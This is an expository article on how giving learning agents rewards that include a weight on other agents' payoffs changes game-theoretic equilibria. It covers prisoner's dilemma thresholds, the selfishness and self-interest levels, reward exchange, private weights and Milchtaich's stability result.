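# Equilibria of learning agents whose rewards depend partly on each other's outcomes

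## Rewards that include another agent's outcome

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in one environment, and each adjusts its behaviour by trial and error so as to collect more reward. Usually a designer rewards each agent for its own results alone. The designer can also add some fraction of what another agent receives. Write P₁ and P₂ for the material payoffs of two agents, meaning what each receives from the game or environment before any weight on others comes in. Agent 1 then trains on

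u₁ = P₁ + r P₂

and agent 2 on u₂ = P₂ + r P₁. The number r is the weight on others. At r = 0 the agents are selfish, at r = 1 both maximise the same total, and below 0 they are spiteful, since each gains when the other loses. The question is whether agents with such rewards end up where selfish agents would, or settle somewhere else.

The sum is much older than machine learning. The economist Francis Edgeworth named the weight the "coefficient of effective sympathy" in 1881 (Milchtaich 2012, *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*). Biologists use the same expression for inclusive fitness, which is an organism's own reproductive success plus that of its relatives, multiplied by their relatedness (0.5 for full siblings, 0.25 for half-siblings). The sum is a narrow model of concern for others because it leaves out people who dislike inequality itself, or who respond to what they believe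 the other intends, although some richer models come close to it when altruism or spite is weak.

### Equilibrium, learning and selection

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates most of the terms. Two agents each cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each agent a reward of 2, and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. This is a social dilemma because each agent can gain by defecting, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

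A best response is the action that brings an agent the most reward given what the others do. For a selfish agent in this game, defection is the best response to both cooperation (3 against 2) and defection (1 against 0). In a Nash equilibrium, every agent plays a best response, so none can increase its own reward by changing its strategy alone. Selfish agents have one equilibrium here, mutual defection. When r is positive, an agent's reward also includes r times the other agent's payoff. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 2 + 2r and defecting is worth 3. Against a defector, the values are 3r and 1 + r. Cooperating is the better response in both cases when r is above ½. At r = 0.6, mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium, even though the material payoffs have not changed.

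A learning agent develops its strategy through experience rather than working out best responses in advance. For example, an agent might play this game thousands of times and make whichever action has earned more reward slightly more probable. Two selfish agents that learn this way tend to drift into defection. In other games, the process is not guaranteed to settle at a Nash equilibrium, and if there are several, the one it reaches is not fixed in advance.

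Most experiments with learning agents involve more than a single choice. In a Markov game, the agents act over many steps, and their joint actions change a shared state and bring each agent a reward. An agent's payoff is its expected total reward over an episode, with later rewards discounted. Its strategy is a policy, a rule from what it observes to what it does. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) studied one such game, Commons Harvest, in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. Seven agents pick apples worth 1 each. Picked apples regrow with a probability proportional to the number left in the patch, and a patch with no apples left never recovers. Cooperation in such games is a matter of degree, such as how many apples an agent leaves on the trees.

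Evolutionary models instead judge a strategy by its material payoff, which stands for reproductive success and determines whether the strategy spreads or shrinks in a large population. Let P(x, y) be the material payoff from playing x against y. Strategy x is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative y, P(x, x) > P(y, x), or, where those two tie, P(x, y) > P(y, y). In a population of defectors who meet at random, a rare cooperator earns 0 while the rest earn 1, so defection is stable. The weight r does not appear in these inequalities, so selection can favour one weight over another only through the behaviour that the weight produces and the material payoffs that follow.

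### Writing the weight

Authors write the weight in several ways, and the same number can mean quite different things. The form above adds r times the other's payoff. A second form splits a fixed total, (1 − a) × own + a × other, so that a = ½ already means equal concern and a = 1 means no concern for oneself at all. The third is reward exchange, in which each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

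u_i = s P_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the others' payoffs).

Willis and colleagues call s the self-interest of the agents. Dividing the expression by s gives the weight on every other agent, r = (1 − s)/((n − 1)s), so s = 1/(1 + (n − 1)r).

Dividing an agent's reward by a positive constant doesn't change the order of its options, so its best responses and the equilibria stay the same. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) used this fact to show that four versions of these rewards then in use were equivalent. The paper's version adds α times the total payoff, including the agent's own, to each agent's payoff. The "selfishness level" of a game is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest total payoff is also a Nash equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma above has a selfishness level of 1, which converts to r = ½, the threshold already found.

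| Agent's reward | Implied weight r on each other agent | Value at which r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| own + r × others | r | 1 |
| (1 − a) own + a × other, two agents | a/(1 − a) | a = ½ |
| s own + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × others | (1 − s)/((n − 1)s) | s = 1/n |
| own + α × total | α/(1 + α) | only in the limit of large α |
| own + λ/(n − 1) × others | λ/(n − 1) | λ = n − 1 |

The usual mistake is to overlook group size. An agent that keeps half its reward has r = 1 with one partner but only r = 1/6 with six. In Commons Harvest, where n = 7, the largest kept share at which Willis and colleagues found full cooperation was s = 0.29, which gives r = 0.71/(6 × 0.29), or about 0.4. That is much closer to self-interest than "gives away 71 per cent of its reward" suggests. The last row of the table comes from *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025),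 which infers agents' altruism from their behaviour. On its scale, −1 is spiteful, 0 is selfish and 1 is equal concern for oneself and for the others taken together. In a group of seven, λ = 1 therefore corresponds to r = 1/6, and the agents' interests coincide fully only at λ = 6.

However, if a learner follows gradients with a fixed learning rate, halving its rewards also halves each step it takes. Its resting points stay the same, but its speed and the size of its random fluctuations around them may change.

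Using a single r also means that every agent weights every other agent equally. An earlier paper by the King's College group, *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), replaces s with a matrix that specifies how much of its reward each agent passes to each of the others. In one three-player prisoner's dilemma with uniform exchange, cooperation is dominant (best whatever the others do) only if agents keep at most 3/5 of their rewards. If transfers are fitted to each pair, every agent can keep 3/4 and cooperation is still dominant.

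### Valuing another's payoff or its utility

So far agent 1 has valued agent 2's material payoff. It could instead value agent 2's whole utility, which already includes a share of agent 1's. The definitions then run in a circle:

U₁ = P₁ + ρU₂ and U₂ = P₂ + ρU₁.

Putting the second equation into the first gives U₁ = P₁ + ρP₂ + ρ²U₁, and hence

U₁ = (P₁ + ρP₂)/(1 − ρ²).

For ρ between −1 and 1, the denominator is a positive constant, so two such agents behave exactly like two agents who weight each other's material payoffs by r = ρ. With more than two agents, the circular dependence changes the weight, because each agent's reward also depends on another's payoff through the rewards of the remaining agents. If n agents share the same non-negative ρ, the implied weight is r = ρ/(1 − (n − 2)ρ), provided that (n − 1)ρ is below 1. With seven agents, for example, ρ = 0.1 gives r = 0.2.

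When the weights take the (1 − a) form, even two agents can behave differently depending on whether they value each other's material payoffs or utilities. Geary and Gouk (2020), in *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards*, solved the utility version for two cars, one of which needs to change lanes in front of the other. Their solution implies r₁ = a₁(1 − a₂)/(1 − a₁). If both drivers have a = 0.9 and value material payoffs, r is 9 and they clash because each would rather give way. If they value utilities, r is 0.9 and they clash because each would rather go first. Over all combinations of a₁ and a₂, the drivers clashed in 50% of cases with material payoffs and about 39% with utilities.

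The circular form can also have no solution, more than one, or an absurd one. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) collects the standard examples. If each agent's utility is 1 plus the other's, no pair of finite numbers satisfies both equations. If each is the square root of the other's, both (0, 0) and (1, 1) do, so the same actions could leave the pair happy or miserable. If each is x_i + 2U_j, where x_i is something agent i enjoys, the unique solution is U_i = −(x_i + 2x_j)/3, so more of what either agent enjoys makes both worse off. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studied when such a system gives each agent a unique utility for each allocation of goods, using the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices, in which each diagonal entry outweighs the rest of its row.

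Ray and Vohra proved that, in well-behaved systems, every Nash equilibrium is Pareto optimal if others' actions affect an agent only through others' utilities. Pareto optimal means that no other outcome makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The result does not resolve social dilemmas in general. In a prisoner's dilemma, the other agent's action directly affects an agent's payoff, and any attempt to rewrite the game in the required form violates one of the theorem's conditions. Reward exchange avoids the circularity of utilities that depend on each other, because agents share only the rewards the game gives them, not what they hold after sharing.

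### Complements, substitutes and concavity

How much a weight changes behaviour depends on how the agents' actions interact. Suppose each action is a number, such as an amount of effort. Actions are strategic complements if, when one agent does more, the other gains more from doing more. This means the cross-derivative ∂²P/∂x∂y is positive; if it is negative, the actions are strategic substitutes. Effort is a complement when P(x, y) = xy − x²/2, which has a cross-derivative of 1. Effort is a substitute when two agents contribute to a common good with diminishing returns, as in P(x, y) = √(x + y) − cx. The more one agent gives, the less a further unit from the other achieves.

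Bergstrom (1993), in *On the Evolution of Altruistic Ethical Rules for Siblings*, uses a test that needs no derivatives and so works for actions such as "cooperate" too. Actions are complements if, for every x and y,

P(x, x) + P(y, y) ≥ P(x, y) + P(y, x),

and substitutes if the inequality always runs the other way. In words, total payoff is at least as high when both agents copy one action, chosen at random, as when they split the two between them. The derivative condition implies this one. Take x < y and compare the gain from moving up from x to y when the other plays y with the same gain when the other plays x:

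[P(y, y) − P(x, y)] − [P(y, x) − P(x, x)].

This difference equals the integral of the cross-derivative over the square where both actions run from x to y. If the cross-derivative is nonnegative everywhere, so is the integral, and rearranging the terms gives the test.

A game can pass the test without meeting the derivative condition, although a note in Bergstrom's paper calls the two equivalent when actions lie on an interval. Consider P(x, y) = xy(x − y)/2. Both sides of the test are zero for every pair of actions, so the game passes the test for both complements and substitutes. But its cross-derivative is x − y, which is positive for the agent doing more and negative for the one doing less. A result proved under the derivative condition may fail in a game that passes only the test.

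The prisoner's dilemma above is exactly on the boundary, since 2 + 1 = 0 + 3. Its payoffs are additive because cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, whatever the other does. The stag hunt is a clear case of complements. Two hunters who both stay at their posts catch a stag worth R > 1 to each. Either can leave to catch a hare worth 1, and a hunter who stays alone gets nothing. Here R + 1 exceeds 0 + 1.

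A function is concave in a variable if each equal step in that variable adds no more than the one before or, for a smooth function, if its second derivative is never positive. Any point where a concave function's slope is zero is a maximum. For example, x − x² is concave and has its maximum at x = ½, where its slope is zero. The slope of x² − x is also zero at x = ½, but this function isn't concave and the point is a minimum, so an agent climbing the slope moves away from it. If an agent's reward is concave in its own action, any action where the slope is zero is a best response. Concavity in another variable, such as the weight r, is a separate assumption.

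### Better off than whom?

Claims that concern for others "does better" than selfishness rest on different comparisons, which can give conflicting answers within one game. Milchtaich compares groups whose members all share the same r, and examines how the material payoff at equilibrium changes with r. In the prisoner's dilemma, members of a group with r = 0.6 cooperate and earn 2 each, while members of a selfish group earn 1 each. Milchtaich warns that the model is unsuited to studying how an individual's attitude affects their own success.

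Answering that question requires putting both kinds of agent in the same population. An agent with r = 0.6 cooperates even with a defector, so when it meets a selfish agent, it earns 0 and the selfish agent earns 3. The weight that raised payoffs when the whole group held it therefore leaves a lone holder worse off than the selfish agents around it. Economists study this case with the indirect evolutionary approach. In that approach, as *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes it, agents play a game rationally according to their preferences, while selection acts on those preferences through the fitness that results. An altruistic or spiteful preference can then benefit its holder if it changes what rivals do, but in this example it cannot, because a selfish rival defects in any case.

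Bergstrom compares evolved behaviour with the behaviour of agents who give another's payoff a fixed weight. In his model, genes fix siblings' actions and nobody has preferences. He asks whether siblings nevertheless act as if each gave the other's payoff a weight of ½, their relatedness. They do when payoffs are additive, but they need not in the stag hunt with R = 3. Suppose everyone hunts hares. An agent with r = ½ would continue, because it would get 0 + ½ from switching to stag alone and 1 + ½ from hunting hares. But a rare gene for hunting stag has an even chance of also being present in a carrier's sibling, so its carriers earn 3/2 on average while everyone else earns 1, and the gene spreads.

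## When valuing another's reward changes the equilibria

Suppose agent 1 considers switching from one action to another while agent 2 keeps to the same action. The switch changes agent 1's material payoff by ΔP₁ and agent 2's by ΔP₂, so it changes agent 1's reward by

Δu₁ = ΔP₁ + r ΔP₂.

A selfish agent switches actions when ΔP₁, the resulting change in its own reward, is positive. An agent that also gives weight r to the other agent's reward, which changes by ΔP₂, acts differently only if adding r ΔP₂ reverses the sign of ΔP₁ or breaks a tie. In some games this never happens, so agents that value each other's rewards have the same equilibria as selfish ones.

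### Games in which the weight makes no difference

In a two-player zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss. Then P₂ = −P₁, and agent 1's reward is

P₁ + r P₂ = (1 − r) P₁.

In a two-player zero-sum game, P₂ = −P₁, so agent 1's reward P₁ + rP₂ equals (1 − r)P₁. For any r below 1, this is its own payoff times a positive number, so its best responses stay the same. Two chess programs with r = 0.5 would be playing for half the stakes. At r = 1, their rewards would always be zero and any pair of strategies would be an equilibrium. Above 1, each would try to lose. Best responses also stay the same for r below 1 in zero-sum games with more players if every agent weights all the others equally, because agent 1 then adds r times the others' total payoff, which is −P₁. This can fail if an agent in a three-player game cares about only one opponent, since it may gain by helping that opponent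 against the remaining player.

The weight is equally irrelevant when all agents receive the same payoff P. With two agents, each has the reward (1 + r)P, which is a positive multiple of P for any r above −1, so caring more about a teammate can't remove a bad equilibrium. In one of Apt and Schäfer's examples, both agents receive 1 if both choose A, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone, and it remains one at every positive weight.

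Finally, r has no effect on agent 1's behaviour if agent 1's action doesn't affect agent 2's payoff, because ΔP₂ is then zero for every switch. It doesn't matter whether agent 2's action affects agent 1's payoff. For example, if a factory pollutes a river and a fishery downstream has no effect on the factory, the fishery owner's concern for the factory changes nothing, but the factory owner may pollute less out of concern for the fishery.

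### Jumps and gradual shifts

In mixed-motive games, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Switching actions can raise one agent's payoff while lowering the other's, and the ratio of gain to loss can vary from switch to switch. The effect of placing a small weight on the other's reward depends on whether the agents choose from a list of actions or a continuous range.

With finitely many actions, small weights usually do not change the equilibria. Suppose that at some equilibrium, any switch would lower the switching agent's own payoff by at least m and change the other agent's payoff by at most M. The term r ΔP₂ cannot outweigh that loss while r is between −m/M and m/M, so the equilibrium remains. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, m is 1 and M is 2 for mutual defection, which remains an equilibrium until r = ½.

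Even a small weight r on another agent's reward can change the equilibria in two cases. An agent whose own reward is the same whether or not it helps will help at any positive r. And if agents randomise between actions in equilibrium, the probabilities usually shift with any change in r, because an agent randomises only when its options are worth exactly the same to it, and r alters what they are worth.

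With continuous actions and smooth payoffs, even a small weight r on the other agent's payoff can change an equilibrium inside the action range. If x is agent 1's action, its selfish best response satisfies ∂P₁/∂x = 0, so the slope of its weighted reward at that point is r ∂P₂/∂x. For any nonzero r, this slope is nonzero unless agent 1's action has no marginal effect on agent 2, so agent 1 can do better by changing its action.

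A commons game that Apt and Schäfer analyse gives a worked case. Two agents take fractions x and y of a resource, and agent 1's payoff is x(1 − x − y), or zero if they take more than everything. With weight r, agent 1 maximises (x + ry)(1 − x − y), which is concave in x and has zero slope where

1 − 2x − (1 + r)y = 0.

If both agents have the same weight r, each takes 1/(3 + r), so any increase in r reduces consumption a little. Selfish agents (r = 0) take 0.333 each, agents with r = 0.1 take 0.323, and agents with r = 1 take 0.25, which maximises the total payoff.

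A small weight on another's reward can leave an equilibrium at the edge of the action range unchanged, as it can with discrete actions. Suppose a selfish agent contributes nothing to a common fund because each unit would lose it money. A small positive weight may reduce the loss without turning it into a gain, in which case the agent still contributes nothing.

### The two thresholds of the prisoner's dilemma

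A prisoner's dilemma has four payoffs, T > R > P > S. Two cooperators receive R each, and two defectors receive P each. (P without a subscript is the payoff from mutual defection here.) If only one agent defects, the defector receives T and the cooperator receives S. We also assume that 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff.

Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth R + rR and defecting is worth T + rS. Cooperation is a best response when r is at least

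r_C = (T − R)/(R − S).

The numerator is what an agent gains by defecting on a cooperator, and the denominator is what the cooperator loses. Against a defector, cooperating is worth S + rT and defecting P + rP, so cooperation is a best response when r is at least

r_D = (P − S)/(T − P).

This is the cost of helping a defector divided by the benefit to the defector. The order of the two thresholds depends on whether the actions are complements or substitutes, since

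(T − R)(T − P) − (P − S)(R − S) = (T − S)(T + S − R − P).

Since T − S on the right is always positive, r_C is the larger threshold when T + S exceeds R + P, and r_D is larger when T + S is less than R + P. If the two sums are equal, the thresholds coincide and the agents go straight from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

In Game A, (T, R, P, S) = (10, 6, 1, 0). The actions are substitutes because T + S = 10 exceeds R + P = 7. Cooperating with a defector lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the defector's by 9, so r_D is 0.11. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers its own payoff by 4 and raises the other's by 6, so r_C is 0.67. At r = 0.4, an agent facing a cooperator values defection at 10 and cooperation at 8.4. Facing a defector, it values cooperation at 4 and defection at 1.4. Each agent therefore wants to do the opposite of the other. In equilibrium, one cooperates and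 gets a material payoff of 0, while the other defects and gets 10, even though both care about each other equally.

In another equilibrium, both agents randomise, each cooperating with probability (9r − 1)/(3(1 + r)). This probability rises smoothly from zero at r_D to one at r_C, and is 62% at r = 0.4. Two agents that must use the same strategy would therefore become more cooperative gradually as r increases, although each chooses between only two actions.

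In Game B, (T, R, P, S) = (8, 7, 3, 0). The actions are complements because 7 + 3 exceeds 8 + 0. Defecting on a cooperator raises the agent's own reward by 1 and lowers the cooperator's by 7, so r_C is 0.14. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's own reward by 3 and raises the defector's by 5, so r_D is 0.60. At r = 0.4, an agent facing a cooperator values cooperation at 9.8 and defection at 8, while an agent facing a defector values defection at 4.2 and cooperation at 3.2, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. An agent does better by cooperating if it thinks the other will cooperate with probability above 36%, so the outcome depends on expectations or, for learning agents, on how they learn and where they start.

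| Both agents' weight | Game A (substitutes) | Game B (complements) |
|---|---|---|
| Below both thresholds | both defect (r < 0.11) | both defect (r < 0.14) |
| Between the thresholds | one cooperates, the other defects | both cooperate, or both defect |
| Above both thresholds | both cooperate (r > 0.67) | both cooperate (r > 0.60) |

The thresholds apply to each agent's own weight. If agent 1 has r = 0.4 and agent 2 is selfish, agent 2 defects in both games. Agent 1 then cooperates in Game A and defects in Game B.

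### How much weight a game needs

In Game B, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at r = 0.14, but agents can remain stuck in mutual defection until r reaches 0.60. Researchers have proposed two measures of how much concern a game requires, and their values differ greatly for this game.

Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level requires only that some equilibrium have the highest total payoff. To calculate it, start from the outcome with the highest total and list every switch by which an agent could increase its own payoff. The "appeal factor" of a switch is the agent's gain divided by the fall in the total. The agent resists the switch when α, its weight on the total, is at least the appeal factor. With a single best outcome, the selfishness level is therefore the largest appeal factor. In a prisoner's dilemma, this is

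α = (T − R)/(2R − T − S),

or 2 in Game A and 1/6 in Game B. These levels convert to r = 0.67 and r = 0.14, which are the two values of r_C.

The level does not depend on the other threshold, r_D. In *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024) worked out when this matters. Their formula for the level, (T − R)/(2R − T), matches the one above when S = 0. They proved that agents with exactly this α no longer face a dilemma if P ≤ T − R, but otherwise face a stag hunt. With S = 0, that condition separates substitutes from complements, except in the borderline case where the thresholds coincide. Game A satisfies it, but Game B does not. They also proposed a version for two-player Markov games that treats each critical state as a small matrix game and takes the highest level among them. One state with a strong temptation to defect can therefore determine the level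 of the whole game.

The traveller's dilemma shows that a low selfishness level does not guarantee a good outcome. Two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, each agent receives that number. Otherwise both receive the lower number, plus b for the agent that named it and minus b for the other. An agent always earns more by undercutting the other by one than by matching it, so selfish agents both name 2. Apt and Schäfer found a selfishness level of (b − 1)/2, which for b = 2 converts to r = ⅓. At that weight, every matching pair is an equilibrium, from both naming 2 to both naming 100. If one agent in a matching pair raises its number, it loses b and its partner gains b, which is not worthwhile at any r below 1.

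The selfishness level also does not depend on how much the group loses when agents are selfish. Apt and Schäfer proved that for any positive selfishness level, and any ratio above 1 between the highest total payoff and the total at the best selfish equilibrium, some game has both. Their proof uses a prisoner's dilemma, where changing P changes how much selfish agents lose but not r_C.

An infinite selfishness level can also mislead. Apt and Schäfer found one for the commons game above and concluded that sharing in the total cannot produce cooperation. If an agent takes slightly more of the resource, starting from the best outcome, its gain is proportional to the extra amount, while the total falls only in proportion to the square of that amount. The appeal factor therefore has no upper limit. The selfishness level is infinite because it requires the exact optimum, which no r below 1 yields.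 Concern for the other agent still changes behaviour, since two agents with r = ½ obtain 98% of the maximum total, compared with 89% for selfish agents.

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter test, requiring cooperation to be dominant. Its symmetrical self-interest level, s*, is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperation remains dominant. (At exactly s*, agents are indifferent between cooperating and defecting in at least one situation.) In a two-player game, s* = 1/(1 + r), where r is the larger threshold. The table applies both measures to Games A and B and to the paper's three examples. One of these is Chicken, in which mutual defection is so bad that each agent wants to defect only if the other cooperates.

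| Game (T, R, P, S) | Selfishness level α | Equivalent r | r needed for dominance | Self-interest level s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A (10, 6, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Game B (8, 7, 3, 0) | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (4, 3, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Chicken (4, 3, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Stag hunt (3, 4, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Game B looks far easier than Game A on the selfishness level, but almost as hard on the self-interest level. The stag hunt requires no concern for the other agent's reward by the first measure and as much as Chicken by the second. Willis and colleagues defend the self-interest level, the stricter test, arguing that agents facing several equilibria may fail to coordinate. It seems the safer standard for a designer who cannot choose which equilibrium the agents will reach, though it may require more concern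 than agents with favourable expectations would need.

Group size affects the two scales differently. Suppose an agent gains 1 by defecting, while cooperating gives the other agents 3 in total, split equally. The formula in the 2023 paper then gives s* = 3/(n + 2), which falls from 0.75 for two agents to 0.33 for seven, although the weight on each other agent is r = ⅓ in both cases. In Apt and Schäfer's n-player prisoner's dilemma, each cooperator instead gives up c so that every other agent gains b. The required weight is then c/(b(n − 1)), which falls as the group grows.

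In a public goods game, a fund multiplies contributions by k and divides the result equally among n agents. An agent contributes when the weight it places on each other agent's reward exceeds (n − k)/((n − 1)k), a threshold that rises towards 1/k as the group grows. Under reward exchange, where each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, contributing 1 changes an agent's reward by k/n − s, so the agent contributes when s is below k/n.

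Willis and colleagues (2025) use a version in which the fund multiplies each agent's contributions by k₁ up to a limit and by a smaller k₂ beyond it. With four agents, k₁ = 3 and k₂ = 1.5, agents contribute up to the limit once s falls below 0.75 and contribute everything once it falls below 0.375. The equivalent thresholds for r are 0.11 and 0.56. The self-interest level is 0.375 because the definition requires full cooperation, although the most productive contributions begin at a much smaller weight on others' rewards. In larger Markov games, where direct calculation is impractical, they estimate the level by training agents.

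The general self-interest level, g*, applies the same dominance test when transfers can differ from pair to pair. A linear program finds the transfers that make cooperation dominant while maximizing the smallest share of its own reward that any agent keeps. In an irregular three-player game from the 2023 paper, each agent can keep at most 36.4% of its reward under uniform exchange, but 48.7% with tailored transfers. The calculation becomes slow for large groups because it checks every combination of actions. It took 86 seconds for 17 agents, and the time roughly tripled with each additional agent.

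Sometimes no uniform weight can make the best outcome dominant. Willis and colleagues construct a three-player game in which total reward is highest when exactly two agents cooperate. Uniform exchange with s = 3/5 makes all three such outcomes equilibria, but because the agents are interchangeable, their rewards don't determine which one should defect. Unequal transfers can settle this if the agents agree in advance who will defect, although some agents then keep only 3/11 of their own rewards.

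### When weights are private

So far the agents have known each other's weights. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, studied a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent knows only its own. An agent that expects the other to cooperate with probability q should cooperate when its weight is at least

[(P − S) + qK]/[(T − P) − qK], where K = T + S − R − P.

As the expectation q rises from 0 to 1, this cutoff moves from r_D to r_C. In equilibrium, the expectation must also be correct, so q must equal the share of agents whose weights exceed the cutoff.

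With substitutes, K is positive and the cutoff rises with q. Fewer agents cooperate when they expect more cooperation, so there is only one equilibrium in which both agents have the same strategy and beliefs. Hashidate found that about 57% cooperate when the payoffs are (10, 5, 1, 0) and the weights are spread evenly from 0.11 to 1.

With complements, the cutoff falls as q rises, so expectations can be self-fulfilling. Hashidate's example has payoffs (2, 1, 0, −2) and weights spread evenly between the thresholds of ⅓ and 1. With these same payoffs and weights, everyone defects if agents expect no cooperation, and everyone cooperates if they expect full cooperation. But the defecting equilibrium is fragile. If agents expect 10% to cooperate, the cutoff drops to 0.905 and 14% want to cooperate, which justifies a higher expectation, and so on up to full cooperation.

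The two equilibria also depend on every weight lying between the thresholds. Suppose instead that weights in Game B are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The 40% of agents with weights above 0.60 cooperate whatever they expect others to do. Once others anticipate this, the cutoff falls to 0.38 and 62% cooperate. That lowers the cutoff again, and the process continues until it reaches the only equilibrium, where 78% cooperate. A minority of strongly altruistic agents can thus remove the coordination problem, although 22% of agents still defect.

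Hashidate compares the theory with an experiment on people in which Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) raised R from 3 to 6 while keeping T = 7, P = 2 and S = 1. Cooperation rose from 23% to 60%. Over that range, r_C falls from 2 to 0.2 while r_D stays at 0.2, so the direction of the change fits the theory. However, a larger reward for mutual cooperation would also make cooperation more attractive under many other theories.

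Hashidate also argues that cooperation can collapse when agents distrust their estimates of others' weights and so make them more pessimistic. In the numerical example, which uses the payoffs (10, 5, 1, 0), an agent with enough doubt no longer thinks the other's weight probably exceeds 0.43. Hashidate treats this as the point where cooperation fails. But these payoffs make the actions substitutes, so by the paper's cutoff formula, an agent that expects less cooperation needs a lower weight to cooperate. The cutoff falls from 0.49 at q = 0.57 to 0.22 at q = 0.2. The argument is more plausible for complements. In Game B, an agent that lowers its expectation of cooperation from 78% to 30% needs a weight of 0.43 instead of 0.22 to cooperate.

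## Whether a group that cares more ends up better off

It seems natural that if every agent gives more weight to the others' payoffs, all of them will earn more. For a single agent's decision, this is true. Suppose agent 2 keeps to one action while agent 1's weight rises from r to a larger value s, which is at most 1. If agent 1 now switches actions, the switch must not have raised its reward at the old weight, and must not lower it at the new one:

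ΔP₁ + r ΔP₂ ≤ 0 and ΔP₁ + s ΔP₂ ≥ 0.

Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives (s − r)ΔP₂ ≥ 0, so agent 2 gains or breaks even. The total payoff can't fall either, because ΔP₁ + ΔP₂ is at least ΔP₁ + s ΔP₂, which is nonnegative.

The unstated premise is that agent 2's action does not change. When a whole group becomes more altruistic, everyone's best response changes, and each agent then reacts to the changes in the others. Milchtaich proved that the claim holds in two-player games where an agent's gain from switching actions never depends on what the other does, as in the additive prisoner's dilemma. In other games, these reactions can outweigh the initial benefit.

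### A duopoly with two equilibria

Milchtaich's main example is a Cournot duopoly, a market in which two firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. The firms make the same good at no cost. If total output is Q, the price is

p(Q) = [(Q + 0.4) ln(Q + 1.4)]^(−3/2).

A firm with output q₁ earns q₁p(Q), where p(Q) is the price when the two firms' total output is Q. If it gives weight r to the other firm's earnings, it maximises (q₁ + r q₂)p(Q), where q₂ is the other firm's output. Extra output lowers the price for both firms, so when r is higher, each firm has a reason to produce less, whatever the other produces.

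When r is close to zero, this market has two equilibria, and the firms produce equal amounts in each. The values below follow from the price function.

| Weight r | Low equilibrium: output per firm | Low equilibrium: profit per firm | High equilibrium: output per firm | High equilibrium: profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1.74 | 0.114 | 2.50 | 0.079 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.159 | 3.89 | 0.050 |
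| 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.268 | 13.4 | 0.015 |

At the low-output equilibrium, altruism raises profits and spite lowers them. At the high-output equilibrium, the effects reverse, and two slightly spiteful firms earn more than two selfish ones.

The difference comes from the slope of the best-response curve, which gives one firm's best output for each output of the other. Near both equilibria, a firm does best to produce more when its rival produces more. Call the slope m, and suppose a small rise in r lowers the best response by d at every output. If m is below 1, a cut of d by one firm leads the other to cut a further md, then the first cuts m²d, and so on. The cuts add up to d/(1 − m). At the low-output equilibrium m is 0.91, so output falls by about 11d. At the high-output equilibrium m is 1.06, so each cut is larger than the last, and the only nearby equilibrium after the rise in r is about 16d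 higher than the old one.

But firms would be unlikely to stay at the high-output equilibrium. If both selfish firms produce slightly more than 3.89, each wants to produce still more, and if they produce slightly less, output falls to 1.25. This tipping point rises to 13.4 at r = 0.05, so two firms producing 3.89 when they became slightly altruistic would cut output to 0.73 and earn 0.268 each instead of 0.050. Profits at the unstable equilibrium fall because more starting points now lead away from it to the low-output equilibrium.

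### Static stability

Milchtaich's general result relies on static stability, which depends only on agents' incentives near an equilibrium and not on how they adjust. Let u be an agent's reward including its weight on the other. In a symmetric two-player game, strategy y is statically stable if, for every other strategy x close to it,

[u(x, y) − u(y, y)] + [u(x, x) − u(y, x)] < 0.

The first bracket is an agent's gain from moving from y to x while the other plays y. The second is its gain from the same move when the other already plays x. If the sum is always positive nearby, y is definitely unstable. When the strategy is a single number, static stability means that the best-response slope is below 1, except in borderline cases. When agents randomise over a finite list of actions, static stability is the same as evolutionary stability.

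The theorem applies to symmetric games in which all agents share the same r. Suppose the equilibrium strategy changes continuously as r rises, with r no greater than 1. Material payoffs then rise if the equilibria along the way are statically stable and fall if they are definitely unstable, except that payoffs stay the same wherever a change in r doesn't change the equilibrium.

With two agents, the core of the proof takes a few lines. Write V(x) for P(x, x), the material payoff when both agents play x. Substituting P(x, y) + r P(y, x) for u(x, y) turns the stability condition for y into

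(1 + r)[V(x) − V(y)] + (1 − r)[P(x, y) − P(y, x)] < 0.

Now let y be the equilibrium strategy at r, and x the one at a slightly higher weight s. Since x is stable at s,

(1 + s)[V(y) − V(x)] + (1 − s)[P(y, x) − P(x, y)] < 0.

Multiplying the first inequality by 1 − s and the second by 1 − r, then adding them, cancels the terms in P and leaves 2(r − s)[V(x) − V(y)] < 0. Since s > r, it follows that V(x) > V(y). Reversing both inequalities proves the result for unstable equilibria.

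When strategies are single numbers and payoffs are smooth, Milchtaich also gives the size of the effect:

dV/dr = −(1 − r)(u₁₁ + u₁₂)(dy/dr)².

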